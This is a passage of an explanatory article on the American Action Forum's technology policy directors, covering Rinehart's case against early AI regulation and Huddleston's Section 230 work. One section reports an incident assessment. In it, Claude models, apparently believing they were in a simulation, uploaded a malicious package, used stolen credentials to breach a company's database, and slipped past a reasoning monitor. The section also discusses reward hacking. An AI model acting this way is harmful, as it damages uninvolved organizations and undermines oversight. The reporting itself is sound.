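# The American Action Forum's Technology Policy Directors and Their Writing on AI

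## The American Action Forum and its technology policy post

The American Action Forum (AAF) is a center-right policy institute in Washington, D.C. Its president is the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who ran the Congressional Budget Office from 2003 to 2005 and advised John McCain's presidential campaign in 2008. The institute's staff write about health care, taxes, immigration, trade, labor, regulation and technology, mostly for people who make federal policy or report on it. The Director of Technology and Innovation Policy is responsible for everything AAF publishes on technology. Will Rinehart, Jennifer Huddleston and Jeffrey Westling held that post in turn, and Nick Krosse holds it in 2026. Rinehart was in the job by 2016, so the four directors' writing on AI, online speech and new technology spans about a decade. It shares one broad political standpoint.

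### Founding and the American Action Network

The American Action Forum's *About* page dates its founding to 2009. According to the *American Action Forum* entry in InfluenceWatch, an online directory of advocacy groups, Republican strategists and former officeholders created it alongside the American Action Network. Work began in early 2010, when Democrats held the White House and wide majorities in both chambers of Congress. The founding board included Jeb Bush, a former governor of Florida, and two former chairmen of the Republican National Committee, Haley Barbour and Ed Gillespie. Observers compared the venture to the Center for American Progress, which the Democratic strategist John Podesta had founded during George W. Bush's presidency and which also paired a research group with an advocacy group.

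Tax law explains why AAF is paired with the Network. AAF is a 501(c)(3) charity, so its donors can deduct their gifts, but it may not take part in election campaigns. The Network is a 501(c)(4) group, so it can do some campaign spending, but its donors get no charitable deduction. Neither has to disclose its donors to the public. FactCheck.org described AAF as the Network's "policy arm" in its 2010 profile *American Action Network*. The Network went on to spend about $26 million on the 2010 elections, most of it to defeat Democratic candidates. It was the second-biggest outside spender of the cycle, according to a count quoted in a later FactCheck.org profile, *American Action Network / American Action Forum*.

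AAF and American Action Network are separate organizations with financial and other ties. AAF describes itself as "not affiliated with or controlled by any political group," and its donation page says it spends none of its time on lobbying. Yet American Action Network's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for the year to June 2024 records a $450,000 grant to AAF for "issue support." Both organizations list their address as the fifth floor of 1747 Pennsylvania Avenue. The Congressional Leadership Fund, a political committee that works to elect Republicans to the House, lists the same address and received $20 million from the Network that year. Norm Coleman, the former Republican senator who helped start the Network, sits on AAF's board.

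On the same return, the Network answered "No" when asked whether it was related to any other tax-exempt body. The tax authorities define "related" narrowly, based largely on control, so the answer is compatible with a grant and a shared address. AAF may well be right that no political group controls it, but "not affiliated" is harder to accept in the ordinary sense of the words.

### Size and funding

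AAF is a small institute. ProPublica's *American Action Forum Inc*, which collects its tax filings, shows revenue of $3.98 million and spending of $3.75 million in the year to June 2024. Annual revenue has ranged from about $3.4 million to $5.7 million since 2011. Built In's *American Action Forum*, a page on a jobs site, lists 26 employees. Pay for executives and other staff makes up about 61 percent of spending, and Holtz-Eakin earned $306,000. The tax filings for 2020 through 2024 also list the best-paid people below the president. At various times these included the directors of fiscal, health care, regulation, competition and financial services policy, but never a technology policy director, which suggests that the post is more junior than some of the other policy directorships.

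Contributions made up 98.5 percent of revenue in the year to June 2024, and the Network's $450,000 was about 11.5 percent of those contributions. Other donors have disclosed their gifts. The Hewlett Foundation lists $100,000 for general operating costs on its *American Action Forum* (2023) page and another $100,000, about eight months later, on its *American Action Forum* (2024) page.

Grantable's *American Action Forum Inc* compiles grants that other nonprofits reported on their tax returns. It lists $4.9 million in grants to AAF between 2020 and 2024. The Network gave the most, $1.25 million, followed by the drug industry's trade association, PhRMA, with $1.17 million. Telecommunications groups gave much less, with $75,000 from MyWireless.org and $25,000 from the Verizon Foundation. AAF took in roughly $19 million in contributions over about the same years, so these grants account for only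 about a quarter of the total. Individuals and ordinary companies do not file the returns that Grantable compiles, and the sources of most of the remaining money are not public.

Technology companies account for some of that remainder, but the amounts are not public. Around 2019, the campaign-finance news site MapLight reported in *Facebook, Google and Amazon Pour Money Into Policy Shops* that Facebook and Google had both donated to AAF. The companies disclosed which groups they funded but not how much they gave. Google also lists AAF in its 2025 *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations*, which names the politically engaged groups to which its US policy team gives the most.

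Google's support for AAF is a reason for care when a director's argument suits the company, but it is far from proof that the money produced the argument. Google's list runs to several hundred names and includes the Center for American Progress, AAF's counterpart on the left, and Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that often supports tighter rules for technology companies. It also includes TechFreedom, the Mercatus Center and the R Street Institute, where Rinehart, Huddleston and Westling respectively worked before joining AAF. Anyone who builds a career in free-market technology policy in Washington is likely to work at an organization that Google supports, and the directors mostly held their views before they came to AAF.

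### What the director does

AAF advertised the director's post in October 2025 and again, through a recruiter, in January 2026. The fuller text, American Action Forum's *Director of Technology & Innovation Policy* (2025), lists telecommunications first. Candidates need a working knowledge of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and communications networks and licenses the radio spectrum. They must also follow data privacy, spectrum auctions, competition policy for technology companies and telecom mergers. AI is in a second list, of "other topics of interest," with content moderation, media ownership and emerging technologies.

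The shorter text, American Action Forum's *Director of Technology & Innovation Policy* (2026), gives a single list of about eight subjects. The list includes AI regulation but not content moderation, though the text is a summary and the omission may mean nothing. The current director's work also covers more than AI. American Action Forum's *Nick Krosse* page lists his fields as telecommunications, social media and AI, in that order, and includes comments he filed with the FCC in November 2026 on obstacles to building wired networks.

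In the advertisement, AAF asks for "a commitment to free market-oriented policy solutions" and an interest in working for an institute that favors smaller government. Because AAF hires people who are inclined to oppose new regulation, a director's opposition to a particular rule is weak evidence that the rule is bad. The director's reasons deserve more weight, as does a director's support for a new rule.

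The director runs a very small team, manages at least one technology policy analyst, assigns the research and reports to the chief operating officer. One posting on Built In describes a paid, part-time intern who tracks legal and regulatory developments, drafts policy writing and covers events for the director. AAF asks for at least three years of experience in the field, programming skills if possible, and the ability to "shift priorities with little notice."

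The team mostly writes "insights," AAF's name for its standard short analyses. A primer is an insight that introduces policymakers to a subject. The directors also file formal comments with federal agencies, as Krosse did with the FCC, testify to Congress and state legislatures, and write opinion pieces for newspapers and magazines. AAF takes no policy positions as an organization. The views in its publications belong to the experts who sign them, so it is more accurate to attribute an argument to Huddleston or Westling than to AAF.

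### What a short analysis can establish

An insight can work well for setting out an argument with explicit premises and for explaining what a bill would require and of whom. Readers can compare the explanation with the bill's text, and they can ask whether the argument's conclusion follows and whether anyone has evidence for its premises. If the writer predicts an effect, such as a licensing rule driving small companies out of a market, later events may show whether the prediction was right.

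This kind of writing rarely contains new data. AAF promises "data-driven insight," and the advertisement mentions original research, but its list of duties describes the work as "locating data sources," which usually means finding figures that somebody else collected. Two or three people who write to deadline across eight subjects have little time to run a survey or build a dataset. When an insight on AI cites a number, it is useful to check the study behind it.

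AAF sometimes produces its own estimates. The best known, from outside the technology team, is its 2019 estimate of the cost of the Green New Deal, a congressional resolution on climate and jobs. InfluenceWatch gives the result as between $53 trillion and $91 trillion over ten years. The range is wide mostly because the resolution had few details, so the analysts had to make many assumptions. MapLight's article gives only a single figure, $93 trillion. People tend to repeat a large number from a short analysis without its assumptions, and the same is true of estimates of what a technology regulation would cost.

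### Who held the post, and when

AAF's biographies of its former directors don't give dates of service, so the dates have to come from other sources. An advertisement for interns, American Action Forum's *Technology and Innovation Policy Internship* (2016), names Rinehart as director in December 2016. The portrait on American Action Forum's *Will Rinehart* page is stored in a folder dated January 2014. He may have arrived around then, but the folder date doesn't establish when he started, and he could have begun under another title.

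Rinehart had left AAF by June 2020. The evidence is a leaked list of people whom a Google lobbyist had contacted, reprinted in WorldTribune's *Noted* (2020), an article attacking conservatives for siding with Google. The list gives Huddleston's employer as AAF and Rinehart's as the Center for Growth and Opportunity, the research center he joined next. The article is partisan, but WorldTribune had no obvious motive to misstate employers, and an announcement from the center confirms Rinehart's move.

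The date of Huddleston's departure is less certain. NetChoice, the technology trade association that hired her after AAF, has a *Jennifer Huddleston* page with a portrait from a folder dated April 2022, so she had probably left by then. A copy of American Action Forum's *Jeffrey Westling* page saved in August 2024 still lists him as director. He could have started at any time between Huddleston's last confirmed date and August 2024.

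The October 2025 advertisement implies that Westling had left or was about to leave. Built In took down its copy of the listing, *Director of Technology & Innovation Policy*, on April 2, 2026, more than five months after AAF first posted the job. Krosse held the job by June.

| Director | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Will Rinehart | By December 2016, possibly as early as January 2014 | By June 2020 |
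| Jennifer Huddleston | By June 2020 | Probably by April 2022 |
| Jeffrey Westling | Between June 2020 and August 2024 | After August 2024, probably by October 2025 |
| *Post advertised* | October 23, 2025 | Listing removed April 2, 2026 |
| Nick Krosse | By June 2026 | Still in post in November 2026 |

### Terms the directors use

Much of the directors' writing concerns Section 230, a provision of a 1996 US law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. If a customer posts a defamatory review of a restaurant, the restaurant can sue the customer but generally not the website. Section 230 also protects services that remove material in good faith. Its exceptions include federal criminal law and intellectual property. Removing material is one form of content moderation, which also includes a platform's decisions to label, rank or keep what its users post. Spam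 filtering is content moderation, and so is using an algorithm to decide which post comes first.

Soft law means guidance, standards and agreements that steer behavior without legal force, such as a government agency's voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Companies may follow it because customers, insurers or courts come to expect it, but no regulator can fine them just for declining. Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Congress can write it into a statute, or a court can infer it where federal and state law conflict. A federal law could replace state AI rules with strict national ones or with almost none, so people who support preemption may want very different amounts of regulation.

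Narrow AI is built for one kind of task, such as recognizing faces or recommending films, while general AI could handle any task a person can. Policy arguments in the 2010s relied heavily on this distinction, when every system in use was plainly narrow and a writer could set general AI aside as speculation. Chatbots that draft contracts, write software and tutor schoolchildren do not fit the category of narrow AI, so an argument that relied on it needs reexamining.

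## Will Rinehart: the case against regulating AI early

Will Rinehart joined AAF from the policy group TechFreedom, and before that he directed operations at the International Center for Law & Economics. AAF lists his specialties as telecommunications, internet and data policy. He set out his views on how policymakers should approach AI regulation in American Action Forum's *Primer* (2019). AAF released it on January 10, 2019, alongside a list of policy proposals, and the press release, American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence*, credits Rinehart with both.

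Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking had all called for AI regulation by then, but Congress was not close to passing any. Most of the AI bills Rinehart described would only have set up groups to study AI, and he thought Congress should go no further for the time being.

### The argument for waiting

Rinehart starts with the poor record of technology forecasts. One large review found that predictions more than a decade ahead were hardly better than a coin flip, and for decades people have wrongly predicted that general AI was imminent. He reasons that because nobody knows how AI will develop, policymakers should hold back from regulating it.

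The premise that AI forecasts are unreliable is sound, but it doesn't by itself favor restraint. Rinehart quotes a study's recommendation of "greater uncertainty in all types of predictions," which must include predictions that a technology is far away. If forecasts are unreliable, Congress may regulate a danger that never arrives or ignore one that does. The argument for waiting therefore also needs the premise that rules passed too early do more damage than rules passed too late.

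He also argues that AI is a general purpose technology, like electricity or the steam engine, which many industries use in different ways. One industry may need clearer rules, another a change in who is liable for accidents, and another more protection for consumers, so he thinks a single framework would be a mistake. This is a good argument against putting the same duties on a film recommender and a tumor detector, but it is weaker when the problem lies in the underlying model. In 2019 those two products would have been separate systems with little in common. Many products in unrelated industries now run on the same few models, and a flaw in one model can affect every product that uses it.

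Rinehart's premise about damage is that investors and inventors would take a rush to legislate as a signal to put their time and money elsewhere, "as privacy regulation in Europe has shown." He gives no figures. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation had applied for less than eight months when he wrote, so nobody could yet know its long-run effects. He did have some support from a 2018 working paper, in which the economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that venture investment in European technology companies fell relative to investment in American ones after the regulation took effect. That is a short-run result about a privacy law, and it leaves out whatever people gained from better data protection.

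Rinehart argues that restraint wouldn't leave consumers exposed, because soft law could protect them in the meantime. He takes the idea from a 2018 paper, *Soft Law for Hard Problems*, by Ryan Hagemann, Jennifer Huddleston Skees and Adam Thierer. (Huddleston Skees is Jennifer Huddleston, who later succeeded Rinehart at AAF.) The paper describes soft law as an "adaptable alternative" to traditional regulation and legislation. According to Rinehart, it had already worked for autonomous vehicles, internet-connected devices, medical technology, financial technology and electric scooters, but he doesn't say what counted as working. Scooters are an odd example, since San Francisco had made scooter companies obtain permits in 2018, which is ordinary binding regulation. Soft law is also least effective against companies that would rather ignore it, and consumers need the most protection from those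 companies.

### The Kentucky study and slow adoption

Rinehart thought regulation could wait partly because he expected organizations to adopt AI slowly. AI was expensive and, he wrote, most automation projects achieve nothing. If that is right, sudden mass job losses are also less likely.

His example from government is a study of bail in Kentucky by Megan Stevenson, a law professor then at George Mason University. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk assessment when they set bail. The tool estimated how likely a defendant was to miss court or be arrested again before trial. Stevenson examined records of more than a million criminal cases and found that judges set bail quite differently at first, but returned to their old habits over time. The share of defendants freed before trial rose only a little, while missed court dates and pretrial crime also increased.

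Kentucky judges still made the bail decisions and were free to disregard the algorithm's score, although Rinehart says the state meant it to "automate bail decisions." The study is good evidence that professionals can adopt a new tool without changing how they work very much. It is less relevant to AI systems that act without a person approving each step.

Consumers adopted AI much faster than judges did. In his testimony to Congress's Joint Economic Committee, *Gains, Frictions, and Skill Equalization*, Rinehart (2025) noted that ChatGPT had nearly 100 million users by January 2023, about two months after its release, and called it the fastest-adopted consumer technology in history. His 2019 point may still hold for large organizations, which have to change their procedures before a new tool makes much difference.

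### The innovation agenda

The companion document, the American Action Forum's *An AI Innovation Agenda* (2019), has four parts. The first, "End the Techlash," responds to public anger at technology companies after Facebook's scandals in 2018. Rinehart asks policymakers to accept that large firms will lead in applying AI and to be "reticent to punish them for being productive." He also wants the United States to work with European governments so that national privacy laws don't obstruct digital trade.

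However, few critics wanted to punish Facebook or Google for using AI. They objected to how the companies handled personal data and treated competitors, and a very productive company can still do either badly. The argument also suited both companies, which have given money to AAF.

On privacy, Rinehart proposes a Privacy Law Modernization Commission, modeled on the Antitrust Modernization Commission, which Congress created in 2002 and which reported in 2007. A privacy commission on the same schedule would have finished in about 2024. The proposal is in tension with the primer, where he criticizes a bill to create a federal advisory committee on AI. He thought the committee's 19 voting members would struggle to report within 18 months, and he preferred that each agency study its own industries.

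In the rest of the agenda, Rinehart asks the government to do more. He wants more public datasets and an executive order telling agencies to set up working groups on AI. To train workers, he would consider letting students spend federal financial aid on online courses and coding boot camps. He cites an AAF estimate that the country would be 1.1 million science and technology workers short by 2024. He also wants immigration reform and would have the science agencies test innovation prizes as an alternative to grants chosen by committee. Most of these ideas would help AI companies and researchers whether or not Congress regulated AI, so a reader could accept them and still reject his case for waiting to regulate.

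### Reward hacking, supervision and the "terminator scenario"

Rinehart deals with safety in a few sentences, advising policymakers to "temper concerns about the ethical implications of AI." He writes that the "terminator scenario" does not reflect the problems researchers face. They worry about side effects, reward hacking, scalable supervision and bad behavior while a system is learning.

Reward hacking can arise when developers train a system by giving it a numerical reward for good results, and the system finds a way to collect the reward without doing what they wanted. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded whenever its camera sees no mess could cover the camera. Scalable supervision, which researchers now usually call scalable oversight, is the problem of keeping a system under control when people have time to check only a fraction of its work. One approach is to have a second AI system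 check the first and pass suspicious cases to a person.

Rinehart's list closely follows the summary of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues. It is a serious source, though he garbled one phrase into "avoiding side effects that reward hacking," which merges two separate problems. He tells policymakers to be optimistic because companies were hiring ethics researchers and most AI researchers want to serve the public good. But *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is about accidents, the harm that AI systems can do even when their designers mean well, so good intentions give little reason for optimism.

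Amodei now runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

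Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's researchers reran the episode from several points and edited the evidence the model saw. Stronger signs that the target was real did little to change the model's actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Across the incidents, Anthropic identified recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of the task, and biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified carrying on.

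This kind of recklessness is close to the "side effects" on Rinehart's list. The assessment also describes Anthropic's test of a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitor would have missed what Mythos 5 did, because it treated the model's statements about a simulation as true. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behavior. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic also reports that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

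This partly supports Rinehart, who picked the right problems in 2019 but treated them as a reason to worry less. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight, so the incidents look much more like the concrete failures on his list than like *The Terminator*.

### Was general AI far off?

Rinehart wrote that general AI was "still far from full realization." He gave no date, so the claim is hard to test, but recent measurements help. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon," the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour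 in March 2025. By November 2026, the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every variation tried. The individual horizons are less certain, and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human completion times contain a systematic error.

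METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they are self-contained and well specified, so a new hire or freelancer could finish a two-hour task in two hours. An employee who already knew the project might be quicker. Models still do worse where success depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

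Rinehart defined general AI as systems that can handle any task as a person would. Such systems had still not fully arrived almost eight years later, so his sentence remains accurate. His policy advice applies less well now, because he offered it for "narrow AI regulation," and the leading models no longer fit that category.

### When would regulation stop being premature?

Rinehart calls AI regulation "premature," which implies that a right time will come, but he never says when and only hints at what it would look like. He complains that people call for regulation "without detailing the harms, or explaining how the market has failed," which suggests that a documented harm and a market failure would be enough to justify it. He also says that some industries may eventually need new liability rules or consumer safeguards, but that AI's "deep societal impacts" were a long way off. He doesn't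 say how large a harm would have to be, or who would decide.

A good defense of Rinehart is that naming a date would have required exactly the kind of forecast he distrusts. A condition is better than a date, and economists commonly look for a harm and a market failure before they support any regulation. Lawmakers also write better rules once they know what goes wrong. A federal AI law passed in 2019 would probably have focused on face recognition and recommendation feeds, and it might have done little about AI agents that break into other people's computers. Congress could have found that law hard to replace.

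This is persuasive for 2019. By 2026, though, at least one area seems to meet the condition. The organizations that Claude models broke into had no part in Anthropic's tests, and a developer that doesn't bear all the harm it causes outsiders has too little reason to prevent it. Economists call this an externality, a standard example of market failure. A narrow rule requiring developers to isolate such tests from the internet and report any break-in would satisfy the conditions Rinehart hints at.

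Anthropic disclosed the incidents, notified the victims and agreed to let METR investigate, which Rinehart could cite as evidence that voluntary action was working. But these steps all depended on one company's willingness to look for incidents and report them, and its first search missed an incident from January 2026 that it found only in August. Waiting for a documented harm is also a poor policy when the first serious harm could be very large or irreversible.

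Thierer, who co-wrote the soft law paper, has since proposed a more formal kind of waiting. *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium* (Thierer, 2025), submitted to a House committee, recommended a "learning period" moratorium as a remedy for premature AI regulation. A moratorium would at least set a date for the waiting to stop, if it had a fixed end.

### What would an AI law cost?

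Rinehart went from AAF to the Center for Growth and Opportunity, which was then a research center at Utah State University. He is now a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a center-right think tank in Washington, where he works on AI regulation, diagnostic testing, federal agency guidance and the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes American chipmaking. He has paid particular attention to California, and told Reason, a libertarian magazine, that any comprehensive AI regulation there would probably become the national standard in practice.

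Rinehart did not estimate the cost of early regulation in 2019, but he later tried to at AEI. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) examines two rules under California's consumer privacy law and a proposed federal reporting rule. One California rule requires businesses to assess the risks of certain uses of personal data. The other lets consumers opt out of automated decisions on matters such as loans, housing and jobs.

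Economists working for the state estimated that a risk assessment would take a business 120 hours in the first year, which comes to $6,768 at an average wage of $56.40 an hour. The privacy law covers 52,326 businesses, and the economists calculated the total cost if 25, 50 or 100 percent of them had to do an assessment. The three totals averaged about $207 million. The economists expected each later year to cost 15 to 30 percent as much, or $31 million to $62 million.

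Rinehart dislikes the averaging and instead assumes that every covered business must comply. This assumption is better as an upper limit than as a best guess, because the rule applies only to businesses that do certain things, such as selling personal data or processing sensitive data. He then adds up ten years of costs and discounts them at 2 percent a year, since a dollar spent later counts for less today. Using the state's figures, he gets $4 billion to $7 billion for risk assessments and $18 billion to $28 billion for automated decisions.

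Those totals don't follow from his stated inputs. For risk assessments, $207 million in the first year plus $31 million to $62 million in each of the next nine comes to between $486 million and $765 million, and discounting would lower that. Even if every year cost as much as the first, the ten-year total would be only $2.07 billion. His other totals are too high by a similar factor, so the most likely explanation is a misplaced decimal point.

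| Ten-year cost | Rinehart's total | Total from his stated inputs, before discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments, state's average | $4–7 billion | $0.49–0.77 billion |
| Risk assessments, every covered business | $8–12 billion | $0.83–1.31 billion |
| Automated decisions, state's average | $18–28 billion | $1.96–3.09 billion |
| Risk assessments, every covered business, Claude's and Grok's hours | $47–74 billion | $5.2–8.1 billion |

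The last row comes from an exercise in which Rinehart asked the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours, because he suspected that official estimates were too low. For risk assessments, Claude and Grok gave 400 to 580 hours in the first year, against the official 120, and ChatGPT gave 90 to 250. For the federal rule, the official figure works out at 333 hours per company if 15 companies share the burden. Claude gave 1,140 hours, Grok 380 and ChatGPT 280.

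Rinehart concludes that the chatbots "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs" than the official sources. That is true of later years under the California rules, but ChatGPT's first-year figures are often at or below the official ones. It is also unclear why anyone should trust the chatbots over the economists. Rinehart cites a federal audit that found serious errors in official estimates of paperwork, but the errors went in both directions. He was inspired by a 2024 paper by Park and colleagues, who used language models to simulate 1,052 real people. They interviewed those people and checked the simulations against them, but Rinehart did neither. He could test the method on an older rule whose actual costs are known.

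He used the method again on AB 1018, a California bill on automated systems that make or assist important decisions about people. *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025) reports chatbot estimates of compliance costs from $620,000 to $8.3 million per company over ten years. The estimates for the whole economy ran from billions to low trillions of dollars, even if only 5 percent of businesses had to comply. Rinehart calls these numbers rough, and the arithmetic again looks wrong. The $8.3 million figure comes from Claude, which estimated a developer's first-year cost at no more than $132,000. Even at double that amount every year, a developer would spend $2.64 million over ten years.

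The article's better evidence that the bill would be expensive comes from California's own agencies, which together expected to spend perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The State Water Board warned that the bill's definition could cover Excel workbooks. Agencies may exaggerate the cost of a law they don't want, but they know which tools they use.

Rinehart had also tried the method on New York's RAISE Act, a bill aimed at the developers of the most advanced models. The chatbots' estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours of work per company in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. Rinehart stressed how widely the answers varied. Yet even the highest estimate is less than a year's work for one and a half full-time employees, which is trivial for a company that spends billions of dollars on AI. If the estimates are roughly right, the cost of an AI law depends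 mostly on how many businesses it covers. That supports Rinehart's 2019 objection to a single framework for every industry, but not so much his objection to acting early.

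## Jennifer Huddleston: platform liability, content moderation and AI

Jennifer Huddleston, a lawyer, followed Rinehart as director. Much of her work concerns Section 230. Her main argument is that if websites are liable for what their users post, they will either remove far too much or stop moderating altogether, a problem that writers on internet law call the moderator's dilemma. She made this argument at AAF in 2020, when politicians in both parties wanted to change Section 230, and has since extended it to recommendation algorithms and AI.

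### Two lawsuits from the 1990s

American courts traditionally treated a newspaper as the publisher of everything it printed, including other people's words, so the newspaper could be liable for any of it. They treated a bookshop as a distributor, which was liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a book was defamatory.

Online services didn't quite fit either category. David Inserra, Huddleston's colleague at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the two leading cases in *The Future of Online Expression and Innovation Depends on Robust Section 230 Protections* (2026). In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), an online news publication sued over statements in a rival newsletter that CompuServe carried. The court dismissed the claim because CompuServe was a distributor and had no reason to know what the newsletter said. If someone had complained first, CompuServe could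 have been liable for leaving the statements up.

*Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995) arose after a user of Prodigy's "Money Talk" message board accused a brokerage firm of fraud. Prodigy marketed itself as a family-oriented service and removed posts that broke its content guidelines. A New York court decided that this was editorial control, which made Prodigy a publisher.

Suppose a message board finds and deletes nine out of ten defamatory posts. Under *Stratton Oakmont*, it is liable for the tenth. If it deletes nothing, it is safe until somebody complains, as CompuServe was. The owner therefore takes less risk by ignoring what users post, or by deleting anything that might conceivably lead to a lawsuit, than by moderating sensibly and missing a few posts.

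Congressmen Chris Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote Section 230 to remove this problem. Under its first main protection, no service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. The message board is therefore not liable for the tenth post, however many others it deletes. The second protects good-faith decisions to restrict material that a service considers objectionable, which matters when someone sues over the deletion of their own post.

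Inserra says the second protection reversed *Stratton Oakmont*, while Jordan Francis, in the *Minnesota Law Review*, says the first did. Francis's reading fits the facts better, because the brokerage sued over a post that Prodigy had left up.

The law also goes further than *Cubby* did. In 1995, someone used AOL's message boards to advertise items celebrating the Oklahoma City bombing and gave the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Strangers called and threatened him. AOL deleted the advertisements when he complained, but new ones kept appearing. AOL knew about the problem, yet a federal appeals court ruled in 1997 that Section 230 barred his claim against the company. Huddleston points out that victims can still sue the user responsible, but that was little help to Zeran, because the user was anonymous.

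It is hard to know how much liability platforms would have faced without Section 230. Both of the early decisions came from trial courts, and in another case in 1999, New York's highest court refused to treat Prodigy as the publisher of a user's messages. In *Section 230 and the U.S Policy Debates Surrounding Content Moderation*, an overview for the *Nordic Journal of Media Management*, Huddleston (2020) accepts that courts had already limited the liability of libraries, newsstands and newspapers that ran wire stories. She calls Section 230 an "acceleration and clarification" of that trend. On this view, the law's main benefit was to spare companies years of expensive uncertainty.

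### Huddleston's AAF writing

In February 2020, Huddleston wrote *What's Wrong with Changing Section 230?* for the American Action Forum in response to a Justice Department workshop. Some politicians wanted carve-outs, which remove liability protection for one kind of content, such as opioid sales. Others wanted companies to earn protection by proving their political neutrality or following a government commission's "best practices." She argued that such conditions would give officials power over lawful speech, and that carve-outs would lead companies to remove lawful posts along with illegal ones.

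Her best evidence is the effect of a 2018 law, usually called SESTA or FOSTA, that removed platforms' liability protection for content linked to sex trafficking. After Congress passed it, Craigslist closed its personal ads and Reddit removed some of its forums. She also cites lawsuits against Salesforce, a business software company, as an example of wrongdoers misusing innocuous tools. That example looks weaker now, because Backpage, a site notorious for trafficking ads, was a Salesforce customer, and in 2023 an appeals court let a victim's lawsuit against Salesforce go ahead.

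On June 17, 2020, the Justice Department and Senator Josh Hawley each proposed changes to Section 230. In *Section 230* (2020), the department argued that Congress had written the law for a young industry and that technology had changed a great deal since. According to the law firm ZwillGen's *Section 230 Update* (2020), the department wanted to deny the law's protection to bad actors, exclude antitrust cases from it, let the government bring civil enforcement actions, and narrow the kinds of material that platforms could safely remove.

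Axios' *Justice Department reveals proposals to curb platforms' protections* (2020) reported that the proposals included letting people harmed by illegal content sue platforms that deliberately facilitated it. Huddleston replied the next day in American Action Forum's *Does Content Moderation Need Changes to Section 230?* (2020). She pointed to Section 230's existing exception for federal crimes, but a prosecution doesn't necessarily compensate the people harmed.

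Hawley's bill would have let users sue for $5,000 plus legal fees if a platform removed their posts in bad faith or against its own terms. Huddleston warned that it would bring a flood of lawsuits, which seems right, and that smaller companies would suffer most. But the bill covered only large companies, with at least 30 million American users or 300 million worldwide and more than $1.5 billion in revenue. Her objection about smaller companies is much stronger against a full repeal, which would affect companies of every size.

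None of these insights mentions AI. Huddleston's AAF biography lists transportation, data privacy and online liability among her subjects, but not AI. The Nordic overview mentions algorithms briefly, as a tool for finding bad posts and as a possible route to radicalization. She had co-written the soft law paper that Rinehart relied on, so AI wasn't new to her, but it seems to have been a minor part of her work at AAF.

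### Does Section 230 help small companies?

Huddleston's most important economic claim, made in the American Action Forum's *Section 230 as a Pro-Competition Policy* (2020), is that Section 230 helps small companies compete with Facebook and Google. A large company can afford lawyers and moderators, while a startup might not survive one lawsuit, even if it would eventually win. In *The Potential Impact of Proposed Changes to Section 230*, a law review article covering bills up to early 2021, she adds that the law protected today's giants while they were growing, and that repeal would deny their challengers the same protection.

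Engine, a startup advocacy group, estimated in a 2019 report that getting a case dismissed at the outset usually costs $15,000 to $40,000. Huddleston cites the same report for her later statement that discovery, the stage when each side must hand over evidence, can cost more than $300,000. These figures make it plausible that early dismissal matters a lot to a small company, but they don't show how many companies would face such lawsuits or how many would close.

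Her AAF insight relies on examples including Reddit, which had about 350 employees; Etsy, an online marketplace; and Parler, a new competitor to Twitter. These companies grew under Section 230, but the examples don't show that they needed it. Parler also faced a different obstacle in January 2021, when Apple and Google removed it from their app stores and Amazon stopped hosting it.

Inserra cites a more direct comparison from a 2019 study by Mike Masnick, founder of the technology news site Techdirt. About 28 percent of social media startups succeeded, compared with slightly under 8 percent of digital music startups, which had weaker legal protection. But music startups also have to buy licenses from a few powerful record companies, so liability may explain only a small part of the gap.

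There is good reason to expect that Section 230 helps small companies, but nobody has shown by how much. The Internet Association, a trade group for internet companies, told the Justice Department in 2020 that there was an "urgent need for reliable and comprehensive data" on how the law works. It cited the lack of data as a reason not to change the law, but that lack also weakens confident claims about the law's benefits. Huddleston says in the Nordic overview that she did no new quantitative or qualitative research, and she recommends interviewing startups and investors.

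### *Anderson v. TikTok* and a new dilemma

In 2021, Texas and Florida passed laws restricting how large platforms could moderate content. NetChoice, where Huddleston later worked, challenged both. In July 2024 the Supreme Court sent the cases back to the lower courts, but Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform engages in expression protected by the First Amendment when it decides what appears in its feeds.

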